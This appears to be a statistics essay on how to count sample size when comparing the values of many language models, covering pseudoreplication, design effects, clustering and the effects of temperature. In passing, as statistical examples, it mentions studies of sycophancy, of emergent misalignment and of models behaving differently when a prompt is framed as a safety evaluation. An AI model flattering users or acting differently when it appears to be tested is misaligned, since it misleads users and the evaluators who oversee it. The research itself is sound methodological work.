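# Choosing the unit of analysis when comparing values across many language models

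## What is being counted when the values of language models are compared?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People ask assistants built on these models, like ChatGPT and Claude, for advice about work, family and politics, so researchers have begun to measure which values the models' answers tend to favour, such as tradition or individual choice. A typical study asks a few dozen models the same questions, many times each, and collects tens of thousands of answers.

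Researchers need a sample size to say how sure they are that two groups of language models differ in their values. They could count answers, questions, models, or the companies that made the models, and these counts can differ by a factor of thousands. The unit of analysis is the level at which a study draws its conclusion and counts its sample. Choosing it is harder for language models than for a survey of people, because many models are modified copies of one another.

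### A test with no right answers

Most tests of language models score the share of answers that match an answer key, but a value test has no key. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) uses a common form of value test, in which each item is a short scenario with two options. Both options are legitimate, and they represent opposite ends of a value dimension, such as obedience versus emancipation. The designers pick one end as the "counted pole", and a model's score is the share of its answers that fall there, from 0 to 1.

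In one invented item, a daughter wants to leave the family bakery to study music, and the model must advise her either to go or to stay until her parents find help. If the score counts answers that advise her to go, a model that gives this advice in seven out of ten answers gets 0.7 on that item. The model's value score is its average over all the items.

GYROval has 225 items, one for each combination of seven themes, four roles for the model (such as adviser or agent) and eight facets of value, plus one accidental duplicate. Didenko and colleagues gave the English version to twenty models, including two Claude models, two Gemini models and two GigaChat models. They sampled seventeen of the models 30 times per item and the other three 50 times, for a total of 148,500 answers.

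A score of 0.5 on this kind of measure can come from a model that splits evenly on every item, or from one that firmly takes one side on half the items and the other side on the rest. Didenko and colleagues had seen the second pattern in earlier work, and they concede that their score still hides it because it is a mean. Without an answer key, it is also hard to tell a value from a habit. Their word-based check could locate the counted pole in 141 items, and it was the second option in 129 of them. They kept the order of the options fixed in the main run, so a model that merely favoured second options would have scored higher.

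### How one developer ends up with many models

Developers build a model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes the usual post-training steps as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, followed by training towards human or AI preferences, for instance by learning to prefer the better of two candidate answers. Each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one. A model made by further training an existing one is called a fine-tune, and a copy of the weights saved during training is called a checkpoint.

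A single model family can contain many models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family from the Allen Institute for AI with two base models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The release includes twelve finished post-trained models, nine built on the smaller base and three on the larger. Some reason at length before they answer, some answer directly, and some had reinforcement learning applied straight to the base. One of the large reasoning models came from a longer run of the same reinforcement learning that produced another. The team also published all the intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher could fill a panel of thirty models from this one release.

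*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) treats such a lineage as a tree. The pretrained model is the root, every other model has exactly one parent, and models with the same parent are siblings. In statistical terms, the fine-tunes are nested in the base model because each belongs to only one base. In practice, a model can have more than one parent. Ettinger and colleagues merged two parallel runs partway through training their larger base model, then trained the merged model further to produce the finished base. People outside the original developer also add branches. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and found sprawling family trees of very different sizes.

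Product names are a poor guide to what is being counted. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. Two rows in a table of results could therefore represent one network. One product name can also cover more than one model. At launch, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions to Fable 5 on some sensitive topics.

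Each model can produce as many answers as the researcher will pay for. For every next token, the network computes a raw score for each candidate, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Decoding settings control the draw. One of them, temperature, divides the raw scores before the conversion, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses four toy scores, 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of about 0.64 at temperature 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.45 at 2. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Asking the bakery question ten times adds ten rows to the spreadsheet whether the advice varies, as it may at temperature 1, or all ten answers agree, as they probably will at a temperature near zero.

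### Three kinds of unit

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) separates several things that people tend to conflate when they talk about "the sample."

The unit of observation is what one row of the data records: a single response to a single item in a single session.

The experimental unit is the smallest thing that the researcher independently sampled or manipulated, and it depends on the design. Lin treats the model as the unit in a comparison of several models. The unit is the prompt condition in a study of how wording changes one model's answers. It is the session in a reliability test with repeated runs, because answers within a session share a conversation history.

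The unit of analysis is the level at which a researcher draws inferences. Someone who runs each model 20 times, averages the runs and compares the averages is using the model as the unit of analysis, even though each model contributed 20 observations. Lin compares this with a reading experiment, in which a participant who reads 40 sentences provides 40 observations but still counts as one participant.

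"Experimental unit" is a laboratory term with a narrower meaning there. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, defines it as the smallest entity that an experimenter can randomly assign to a different treatment. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, summarize this as "sample size is where you randomise". But nobody randomly assigns models to developers, so when researchers compare existing models, the choice of unit depends on the words "independently sampled" in Lin's definition.

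The kinds of dependence that Lin lists come from repeated queries to one model, from testing one model under several conditions, and from questions that share a scenario. The list omits dependence between two models that share a base. Yet a researcher who picks a base model and then tests two of its fine-tunes has arguably made one independent pick, not two. If so, the model is not always the experimental unit in a comparison of models, even by Lin's own definition.

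Didenko and colleagues used a different unit, the item. They reduced each model's repeated runs on an item to one proportion, which gave 225 observations per model; counting every run would have given 6,750. They asked whether the ranking of their twenty models holds up when the role, topic, language or temperature changes, and they did not treat those models as a random sample. This need not conflict with Lin's choice of the model as the unit, because the right unit depends on the claim being made.

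### Pseudoreplication

Biologists ran into this problem long before language models existed. In an example from Lazic, a researcher treats one rat, leaves another untreated, and counts the synapses on 100 brain cells from each. A test that assumes all 200 counts are independent will very likely find a difference, because no two rats are alike and 100 cells give a fairly precise average for each rat. But the researcher cannot tell whether the difference comes from the treatment or from ordinary variation between rats. For a claim about the treatment, the sample size is the number of rats, which is one per group.

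The ecologist Hurlbert (1984) named the error in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. He defined pseudoreplication as using inferential statistics to test for a treatment effect when the experimenter has not replicated the treatment, or when the replicates are not statistically independent. More generally, the test uses chance variation at the wrong level for the hypothesis. For example, it uses the variation between cells when the hypothesis requires the variation between rats.

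One of Hurlbert's cases is closer to a comparison of existing models, because the investigator only measures what is already there. Hurlbert calls such a study "mensurative", as opposed to "manipulative". The investigator wants to know whether leaves rot at different speeds at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres in a lake, and puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the sixteen bags can legitimately show that the two spots differ, but not that the two depths do, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. It is easy to overgeneralise in the same way when testing models' values. If every open-weight model in a study comes from one developer, a significant result is evidence about that developer's models, but it doesn't establish a claim about open-weight models in general.

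Collecting more measurements from the same units makes false positives more likely. Hurlbert imagined a field whose two halves differ slightly in beetle density, 52 per square metre against 50, and a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. The experimenter sprays one half and samples both. With three samples per half, a standard test set to a 5% error rate wrongly reports an effect 6% of the time. With 30 samples the error rate is 16%, and with 300 it is 88%. If the experimenter instead scatters sprayed and unsprayed plots at random across the field, the error rate stays at 5% however many plots there are. This mistake is easy to make with language models because samples are the easiest thing to add.

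Hurlbert still recommends repeated measurement, because it gives a more precise value for each experimental unit. But it cannot add degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information available for the test. He usually advises computing one mean per experimental unit and analysing only the means.

This mistake, called pseudoreplication, is common among experts. Hurlbert surveyed ecological field studies and found it in 48 of the 101 that used inferential statistics. More than thirty years later, Lazic and colleagues checked 200 animal studies in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46%, and another 32% gave too little information to tell.

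### An invented panel

In a hypothetical example, six developers each have two base models and have made two fine-tunes of each base. A researcher tests the 24 fine-tunes, but not the bases, on the same 100 items and draws 10 samples per item from each fine-tune.

| Level | Number in the invented panel | What each one contains | Answers under each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 6 | 2 base models | 4,000 |
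| Base model | 12 | 2 fine-tunes | 2,000 |
| Model tested | 24 | 100 model–item pairs | 1,000 |
| Model–item pair | 2,400 | 10 samples | 10 |
| Answer | 24,000 | – | 1 |

Every model answers every item, so the items are crossed with the models rather than nested in them, and they do not fit into this ladder. The 2,400 model–item pairs contain only 100 different items, and lopsided wording in one item could push all 24 models' answers in the same direction. So 100 is also a candidate for the sample size.

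Suppose three of the developers are in Europe and three in Asia, and the researcher asks whether models from the two regions differ in their value scores. A simple two-group test on the raw answers compares 12,000 answers with 12,000 and has 23,998 degrees of freedom. The test has 22 degrees of freedom if it uses one mean per model (12 against 12), 10 if it uses one mean per base model, and 4 if it uses one mean per developer (three against three). Because the panel is balanced, the gap between the two regional averages is the same in every version, and only the claimed precision changes.

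Which version is right depends partly on how much the answers resemble one another. If the ten samples for each item always agreed, the 24,000 answers would hold no more information than the 2,400 pairs. If sibling fine-tunes always gave identical answers, the 24 models would provide no more information than the 12 bases. Real data fall somewhere between full agreement and independence, and statisticians express the resulting loss of information as a design effect. The right version also depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. For a claim about developers in two regions, raising the number of samples per item from 10 to 1,000 would produce 2.4 million answers but still only six developers. For a claim that one particular model scores higher than another on questions of this type, the number of developers hardly matters, and the main limit is having only 100 items.

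## Which unit does each kind of claim call for?

Two researchers can correctly use different sample sizes for the same 24,000 answers from the invented panel. A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if the study were repeated many times, so it has no definite value until the researcher decides what would change between repetitions. The researcher might draw fresh answers from the same models to the same items, write 100 new items, or start again with six other developers. The researcher can't tell which of these is right from the spreadsheet, because it doesn't include the items and models that could have been in the study but weren't.

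The choice of unit depends on the estimand, the exact quantity the study is meant to estimate, including the population it refers to. Here are five claims someone might make from the panel if option A is the counted pole.

| Claim | Estimand | What changes between repetitions | Unit | Number in the invented panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This model favours A on these items | Its average probability of choosing A on the 100 items | Answers | Answer, drawn separately for each item | 1,000 |
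| This model favours A on items of this kind | Its average probability of choosing A over all such items | Items and answers | Item | 100 |
| Model X favours A more than model Y does | The average difference between their probabilities over all such items | Items and answers | Item, as a paired difference | 100 |
| This fine-tuning method shifts values | The average change in value score that the method causes, over a population of base models | Training runs and base models | Whatever received the method independently | 12 pairs of siblings, or 6 developers |
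| Language models in general favour A | The average value score over a stated population of models | Models | Whatever the researcher drew independently from that population | 24, 12 or 6 |

### Claims about particular models

Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.9 on half of the items and 0.3 on the other half, so its value score is 0.6. For a claim about these 100 items, the only uncertainty comes from drawing ten answers to each. The variance of a single answer is 0.9 × 0.1 on the first half and 0.3 × 0.7 on the second, or 0.15 on average, so the standard error is √(0.15/1,000), about 0.012. With 1,000 answers per item, it would be 0.0012.

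A claim about items of this kind has to allow for which items the researcher happened to write. The model's probabilities have a variance of 0.09 between items, and the standard error becomes √(0.09/100 + 0.15/1,000), about 0.032. Raising the number of answers per item from 10 to 1,000 only lowers it to 0.030, while using four times as many items would halve it. Evaluators of ability face the same choice. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) credits a report from NIST, the US standards institute, with treating accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it as separate estimands.

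The phrase "items of this kind" also needs a definition. For GYROval, it could mean any items that its generation procedure could have produced. Didenko and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write scenarios, three experts accepted 91 of them, and the model used those as examples when writing the rest, which went through the same screening. Someone could rerun that procedure to get new items. This population is narrower than "dilemmas that people bring to an assistant", but it is reasonably well defined.

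To compare model X with model Y, the researcher subtracts one model's share of A answers from the other's on each item and analyses the 100 differences. Lin recommends this when models answer the same items. Pairing helps because an item with lopsided wording tends to push both models the same way. If each model's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 across items and the two sets correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.019, against 0.042 if the models had answered separate sets of items. Neither figure includes the noise from sampling answers. Small differences still take many items to detect. Didenko and colleagues, who had 225 items, cite a power calculation in which about 1,000 are needed to detect a difference of 0.03 with 80% power.

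Whether X and Y are siblings doesn't matter for this comparison, because the claim is only about those two models. It would matter if the researcher wanted to conclude that X's developer makes models that favour A more than Y's developer does.

### A claim about a training method

Suppose that in each of the panel's 12 sibling pairs, one model was fine-tuned with a new method and the other with a standard one. Subtracting one sibling's value score from the other's removes whatever the shared base model contributes to both, and leaves 12 differences to analyse.

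Now suppose that three developers used the new method on all of their models and the other three used the standard one. The two groups of developers may also differ in their data, their safety rules or the people who rated their models' answers, and any of these differences could produce the gap. The sample size is therefore six developers, even though the panel still has 12 fine-tunes of each type.

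Researchers who train their own models can assign the training method at random. They still need more than one training run per method, because two runs can differ by chance, for example in the order of the training data. If they train one model with each method and collect a million answers, they can show that the two models differ, but not that the methods caused the difference.

### Language models in general

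Suppose the panel's average value score is 0.58, and the averages for the six developers are 0.66, 0.62, 0.60, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.50. If the claim is about these 24 models on these items, the sampling of answers is the only source of error, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.575 to 0.585. If the claim is about a larger population of developers that these six represent, the interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.64, before allowing for the choice of items. Both intervals exclude 0.5, but the second only narrowly.

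The right interval depends on whether the models are treated as fixed or random effects. A fixed-effects analysis estimates effects for the particular models in the study, while a random-effects analysis treats those models as draws from a population. Decades ago, psychologists argued about whether to treat the words in their experiments as fixed or random.

A psychologist might time 50 people as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, average each person's times for the two types, and compare the 50 pairs of averages. If the nouns are read significantly faster, the result supports the prediction that new people would also read these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs. It does not support a claim about nouns and verbs in general, because a few unusually easy nouns could have produced the whole difference. Coleman raised this problem in 1964, and the psychologist Herbert Clark made it famous in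 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers were treating the words as fixed in their statistics but generalising to language. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* points out that the same issue can arise with faces, voices, pictures or logic problems.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this type with no real effect. They analyzed the results with one test that uses people as the units and another that uses words. In extreme cases, the false-positive rate of either test could be at least ten times the intended rate. At the usual 5% setting, that means false positives at least half the time.

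A good reply to Clark is that experimenters rarely draw their words at random. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) wrote *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* to correct misconceptions about his argument. As Schuurman (2011) summarises their position, carefully matching the words in the two conditions, or showing the same words in both, greatly reduces the bias, and then a test across people is enough. The equivalent design for language models gives every base model both a new and a standard fine-tune. Matching can't help support the claim that language models in general favour A, though, because that claim has no second condition to match.

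### Are the models fixed or random?

Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random but models as fixed, partly because researchers pick models "with intent" and partly because they usually don't want to generalise to a population of models. I think only the second reason is good. Psychologists also pick the words for their experiments with intent, often controlling carefully for length and frequency, and Clark's criticism still applied if they made claims about language. Picking models on purpose makes a general claim harder to justify, and the error bar for that claim should still include the differences between models.

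Messing's method shows why the estimand matters more than whether models are labelled fixed or random. Most of the language models in it are judges, which score other models' answers. The statistical model lists the judges as fixed, but the formula for the confidence interval includes a term for generalising to new judges. The intervals are therefore too wide when the target is a fixed panel, and in simulations they covered the true value 99 to 100% of the time instead of 95%. In a safety test with three judges, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and leaving that out would shrink the standard error by a quarter.

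Didenko and colleagues do not treat their twenty models as a random sample. They ask only whether these particular models keep their order, so they can use items as the unit. But people will use a published benchmark on models that were not in the panel. Someone who tests a twenty-first model assumes the twenty are a fair guide to it, and the 225 items provide no evidence about whether they are.

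Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, takes a third approach, from a branch of educational measurement called generalizability theory. There the "object of measurement" is usually a student, and the raters and questions are sources of error. Anand makes the system the object, meaning a model together with a prompt configuration, and studies benchmarks on which language models judge the answers. Two of the quantities in the paper differ in what they require of the systems:

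- The minimum detectable difference between two systems is about 1.96 × √(2σ²_δ), where σ²_δ is the error variance from items, judges and repeated runs. It contains no term for how much systems vary in general.
- Reliability is σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_δ), where σ²_s is the variance between systems. It depends on which systems are in the study.

The bootstrap interval for the minimum detectable difference was about ±7% of the estimate, while the interval for σ²_s was more than 100%. Anand explains that the degrees of freedom for σ²_s are limited to the number of systems minus one, which is 41 here. The 42 systems are 14 models with three prompt configurations each, so for a claim about a population of models, 13 degrees of freedom would be easier to defend than 41.

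Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, doubts that a language model fits either of the usual categories from human research, which are one participant whose repeated responses a researcher can simply average and a population of people who vary independently. Fresh answers to the same prompt may be independent draws from one model's output distribution, but 1,000 of them are not equivalent to 1,000 participants. Lin concludes that researchers have to justify their statistical assumptions instead of borrowing them from human research. In an earlier workflow, Lin advises treating comparisons of very few models as descriptions of those models, and generalising over items from a defined population of questions.

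These positions conflict less than they seem to. Both Messing and Didenko et al. mostly make claims about chosen models, for which fixed effects are appropriate. None of their arguments would support using fixed effects for a claim about models in general.

### Sampling and assignment

Economists have a more precise rule for when to use clustered standard errors, which allow observations in the same cluster, such as workers in the same state, to be correlated. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) argues that the right level of clustering depends only on how the researcher sampled the units and how the units came to receive the treatment. Many economists cluster whenever doing so makes the standard error much larger, but the paper argues that this is a mistake because correlation within clusters is not enough to justify clustering.

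Whether language models from the same family count as independent observations therefore depends on how they were sampled. Suppose a population has 10,000 models in 100 families of 100, and all the models in a family have identical value scores. A researcher who draws 24 models at random from the full list has 24 independent observations of the population, even if some come from the same family. A researcher who draws 12 families at random and then takes two models from each has only about 12, although models within a family are equally alike in both studies.

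The share of the population that the study covers also matters. Abadie and colleagues analysed 2.6 million people from the 2000 US census, in 52 clusters (the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico), and estimated the difference in log earnings between people with and without some college education. The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with it. The conventional clustered formula assumes that the 52 clusters are a small sample from a very large population of clusters, but they are the whole population. Abadie and colleagues' corrected standard error was 0.0035.

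The same reasoning applies to developers. If only eight developers were of interest and the researcher had picked six at random, the finite-population correction would multiply the variance due to the choice of developers by 1 − 6/8, halving that part of the standard error. If the study included all eight, that part would be zero.

Treatment assignment is a separate reason to cluster. If all the units in a cluster receive the same treatment, Abadie and colleagues require clustering even when the researcher sampled the units at random. This is why the sample size was six when whole developers adopted the fine-tuning method. The sample size is also the number of developers when a researcher claims that a developer's region shapes its models' values, because region is then the "treatment" and never varies within a developer. A researcher who only wants to describe how the three European developers'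 current models differ from the three Asian developers' models can treat the developers as fixed.

Researchers can see from their data whether a treatment varies within clusters. But Abadie and colleagues point out that the data can't show whether the sampling was clustered, so researchers have to know that from how they built the sample.

### A panel picked for convenience

Most researchers choose models that are well known, affordable and available through a working interface, rather than drawing them from a list. Some models therefore have no chance of being selected, and nobody knows the chances of the rest.

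This weakens both Clark's argument and the economists' rule. As Koplenig (2019) explains, random sampling lets statisticians quantify the probability of drawing a biased sample, though it does not guarantee a representative one. That probability can't be calculated for a convenience panel. Software will still print a standard error for the average of the six developers, even though its formula assumes they were sampled at random.

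The researcher can either limit the claim to the models in the panel or assume, and openly state, that the missing developers' models vary in the same way as those in the study. Abadie and colleagues see a drawback in such model-based reasoning because it requires researchers to make assumptions about the structure of the errors, but a convenience panel cannot support a general claim without it. The way the researcher chose the models can still guide the choice of unit. In the invented panel, the researcher picked developers first, then two bases from each and two fine-tunes of each base, so the developer is the natural unit to treat as a draw. The interval then reflects variation among developers like those in the panel, but does not cover the bias from leaving out, say, every developer without an English-language interface.

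### Which models are "language models in general"?

A general claim needs a population, and there are at least three candidates.

The most literal choice is all released models. A researcher could sample models with public weights from a list, such as the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face that Laufer and colleagues analysed. But an average that counts every upload equally would mostly describe the largest family trees, including many models that hardly anyone uses. It would also leave out models that developers offer only through their own services.

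Weighting models by use makes more sense if the concern is what advice people receive. Suppose one model handles half of all conversations and has a value score of 0.4, while ten others handle 5% each and score 0.6. The plain average is 0.58, which favours A, but the weighted average is exactly 0.5. A study of the dozen most popular models might cover most conversations, so the number of developers would matter much less. The main uncertainties would be the items and the weights, since companies rarely publish detailed usage figures. The mix of models in a typical research panel is a poor substitute for those figures. For example, GigaChat and YandexGPT models make up a fifth of the GYROval panel because Didenko and colleagues wanted to include Russian models that English-centred evaluations had missed.

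The most ambitious population is all the models that developers could train. People seem to mean something like this when they say that training on web text makes language models favour A. No list of such models exists, and the average across them depends on how likely each way of training is, since a developer could deliberately train a thousand models to favour B. Existing models are also a narrow sample of the possibilities. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (Milička, 2024) notes that they are not independent, because they learn from similar data and newer models learn partly from text that older ones wrote.

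Milička suggests that researchers might establish general claims about models by reasoning rather than by experiment. That could work for a limitation that follows from a model's architecture, but it is less promising for values, which developers can change with further training. Milička also observes that most research so far has tested existential claims ("there is a model that..."). These are much easier to support than general claims, because a researcher needs only one model and enough items to show that a language model can favour A on items of a certain kind.

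## How much do repeated samples, temperatures and prompt wordings add?

Asking the same models the same questions again, trying a second temperature, and rewording the prompt each add thousands of rows of data but no new models. How much information the new answers add depends mostly on how closely they resemble the ones already collected.

### What a second answer to the same item is worth

Suppose a model answers an item m times, and each answer scores 1 if it favours A and 0 if it doesn't. Let σ² be the variance of a single answer and ρ the correlation between any two answers to the same item. The variance of the sum of the m answers has m variance terms, each equal to σ², and m(m − 1) covariance terms, each equal to ρσ². Dividing the total by m² gives the variance of the mean:

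Var(mean) = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The mean of m independent answers would have a variance of σ²/m. The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is because the answers share an item. Didenko and colleagues credit the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Pollsters need the formula when they interview several people on one street, because neighbours tend to resemble one another.

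Dividing m by the design effect gives the effective sample size, m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). This is the number of independent answers that would give the same precision. It equals m if ρ is 0, and 1 if ρ is 1. For any ρ in between, it rises towards 1/ρ as m grows but never reaches it.

For repeated answers, ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between items. It is above zero even though each answer is a fresh random draw, because repeated answers come from the same item. Similarly, flips of a bent coin are independent if you know how the coin is bent, but you learn less about coins in general from ten flips of one coin than from one flip each of ten coins.

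The model in an earlier example chose A with probability 0.9 on half of its 100 items and 0.3 on the other half. The variance between items was 0.09 and the average variance within an item was 0.15, so ρ is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. With ten answers per item, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.375, or about 4.4, so each item provides the equivalent of about 2.3 independent answers. All 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 229 independent ones. The standard error is therefore √(0.24/229), or 0.032, which matches the earlier calculation. Five answers per item would have been equivalent to 2.0 independent answers, and a thousand would be equivalent to just under 2.7.

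### Thirty runs at temperature 0

Repeated runs add almost nothing in GYROval. Didenko and colleagues ran each item 30 or 50 times at temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Six of the twenty models never changed their answer to an item. The median model gave the same answer in about 99.5% of runs, and the least consistent, Sonar Pro, did so in 91.7%.

Some variation remains at temperature 0 because servers process requests in batches, and the contents of a batch can slightly change the arithmetic. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions.

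The intraclass correlation for each model, with the item as the cluster, ranged from 0.748 to 1.000, with a median of 0.985. The design effects ranged from 22.7 to 50.0, and 50 is the highest possible value for a model with 50 runs per item. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, equivalent to between 214 and 296 independent answers. The median number of independent answers was 227, almost exactly the number of items. The figure of 214 comes from three models that gave no usable answer to 11 of the 225 items.

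Treating a model's 6,750 runs as independent would mean dividing by √6,750 instead of √225 when calculating the standard error, making it too small by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. For a model with a value score of 0.65, the 95% interval would appear to be about ±0.011 when it should be about ±0.062.

Collecting one answer per item from each model would have given nearly the same scores and error bars with 4,500 answers instead of 148,500. The other 144,000 answers mainly show that the models are consistent at this setting, and Didenko and colleagues sensibly report them as an agreement rate. These figures are calculated separately for each model, so they don't reflect that two of the twenty models gave identical answers throughout.

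### Low correlations

Even a much lower correlation can make confidence intervals far too narrow, because the design effect multiplies ρ by m − 1. Keough (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in eight variants of Google's Gemini in *The Granularity Gap*. Each variant answered 350 prompts under three sets of instructions, which produced 8,830 scored answers, or about 25 per prompt. The intraclass correlation by prompt was only 0.171, but the design effect was 5.15. Confidence intervals that treat the answers as independent are therefore about 2.3 times too narrow.

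In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, four models answered 120 prompts five times each. For one of the study's outcomes, the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.266, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 396 independent ones.

| Study | Answers per item | Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Answers | Effective sample size |
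|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didenko and colleagues, median model | 30 | 0.985 | about 29.6 | up to 6,750 | 227 |
| *Who Gets Named*, all models | 20 | 0.266 | 6.06 | 2,400 | 396 |
| Keough, all models | about 25 | 0.171 | 5.15 | 8,830 | about 1,716 |

The two lower correlations come from clusters that mix several models' answers to the same prompt. If the models give different answers, the answers within a cluster vary more and the correlation falls. The lower correlations therefore don't mean that repeated answers from any one of those models were nearly independent.

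The design effect is also the wrong correction for comparisons between models that answered the same prompts. In *Who Gets Named*, all four models answered every prompt, so a prompt that makes names likely raises the count for all of them, and its effect largely cancels out in comparisons between them. *Who Gets Named* says that widening the error bars by the design effect "would correct in the wrong direction". The study instead shuffled the outcomes within each prompt 20,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce gaps between the models as large as the observed ones. By the same reasoning, Keough's factor of 2.3 applies to averages over all the answers, but not to differences between Gemini variants that answered the same prompts.

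### Averaging within an item first

The usual way to handle repeats doesn't require anyone to estimate ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes a model's score on an item as x + ε. Here x is the score the model would average over endless attempts at that item, and ε is the luck of one particular answer. If the model answers n items K times each, the variance of its overall score is

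[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

where Var(x) is the variance between items and E(σ²) is the average variance of single answers to the same item. More answers per item shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of a correct answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the question. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, four times by half, and six times by five-ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises raising K, the number of times each question is asked, until E(σ²)/K is small compared with Var(x).

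Miller next averages each item's K answers and calculates the standard error from the n averages, much as Hurlbert advised for repeated measurements in ecology. The spread of these averages already reflects both the differences between items and the randomness of the answers, so the standard error needs no separate correction.

Averaging first also keeps some items from accidentally counting more than others. In Keough's data, 87 combinations of prompt, model and instructions appear five times each, apparently because of reruns after failed batches, so they get five times the weight in every average. Removing the repeats made little difference, moving the average for one condition from 2.21 to 2.22. The imbalance is much larger in Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which drew 50 answers to each of eight standard questions and four to each of 75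 others. The eight questions account for 400 of every 700 answers, so a pooled average would mostly describe them. Nadaf uses the prompt as the unit for statistical tests and warns that treating the answers as independent "would inflate every sample size".

A count of answers can be misleading, as Burnat and Davidson (2026) show in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested whether models refuse more often when a prompt is presented as part of a safety evaluation. They wrote 20 items in two paraphrases each, put each paraphrase in three framings, and drew seven answers for every combination, for a total of 840 answers per model. One model complied with harmful requests in 48 of its 840, but 29 of those 48 came from a single item. Their main test therefore averages the answers within each item and uses a sample size of 20.

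In an appendix, Burnat and Davidson repeated the analysis on the seven items whose paraphrases matched most closely. Seven items were too few for the same test, so they compared 98 matched sets of answers as if each were independent. The p-value for one effect on refusals was 0.001, compared with 0.007 in the main test with all 20 items. They call this test "anti-conservative", meaning that it finds significant results too easily. They attribute the larger effect in this subset to the better-matched paraphrases. They may be right, but counting 98 units instead of seven would lower the p-value even if the effect were no larger.

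Researchers who want to keep the individual answers can resample whole items instead. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) examines whether models water down technical answers for users who mention a disability. The intraclass correlation by question was 0.45, so each question counts as at most 2.2 independent answers, however many answers it gets. To get a confidence interval, the study drew questions at random with replacement, kept all the answers to each question together, recalculated the average, and repeated this 5,000 times. Its main score averaged 0.340, with an interval from 0.301 to 0.387.

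All of this assumes that each repeat starts a new conversation. Asking for several answers in one response takes fewer requests, but the model writes the later answers with the earlier ones in its context. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five probability estimates at once. In a published example, the model listed 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, in that order. Jhang treats such estimates as interdependent rather than as independent samples, and also resamples whole clusters of items to get intervals.

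### Lowering the temperature

Miller warns against setting the temperature to 0 and asking once, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. A researcher might do this to save money, since repeated answers differ only because of random sampling.

His example is a true/false test where the model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more probable answer, so it scores either 0 or 1 on each question. This removes the sampling noise but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

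At temperature 1, the variance of a single answer was already 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, so lowering the temperature doesn't reduce this variance. It only moves the noise into the differences between questions, where repeats can't reduce it. With 100 questions, the standard error at temperature 0 is 0.05 however many times the researcher asks each one, while at temperature 1 enough repeats would bring it down to 0.029.

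Changing the temperature can also change the score. In a second version of the example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions between 1/3 and 1. Its average score at temperature 1 is 2/3. At temperature 0, it gets every question right where that chance was above 1/2, so it scores 3/4.

This matters even more in a value test. A model that advises the baker's daughter to leave in seven out of ten answers gets 0.7 on that item at temperature 1, but 1 at temperature 0. If a model chose A with probability 0.6 on every item, its value score would be 0.6 at temperature 1 and 1 at temperature 0. Both scores are correct, but the first is the average probability of choosing A, and the second is the share of items on which A is the more likely choice. People who ask an assistant for advice get answers drawn at the temperature its developer set, so a claim about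 that advice needs a test at that temperature.

The arithmetic is less straightforward for models that reason at length before they answer. Messing notes that temperature 0 can lock these models into an early choice of words and lead to an answer that doesn't reflect the range of answers they usually give.

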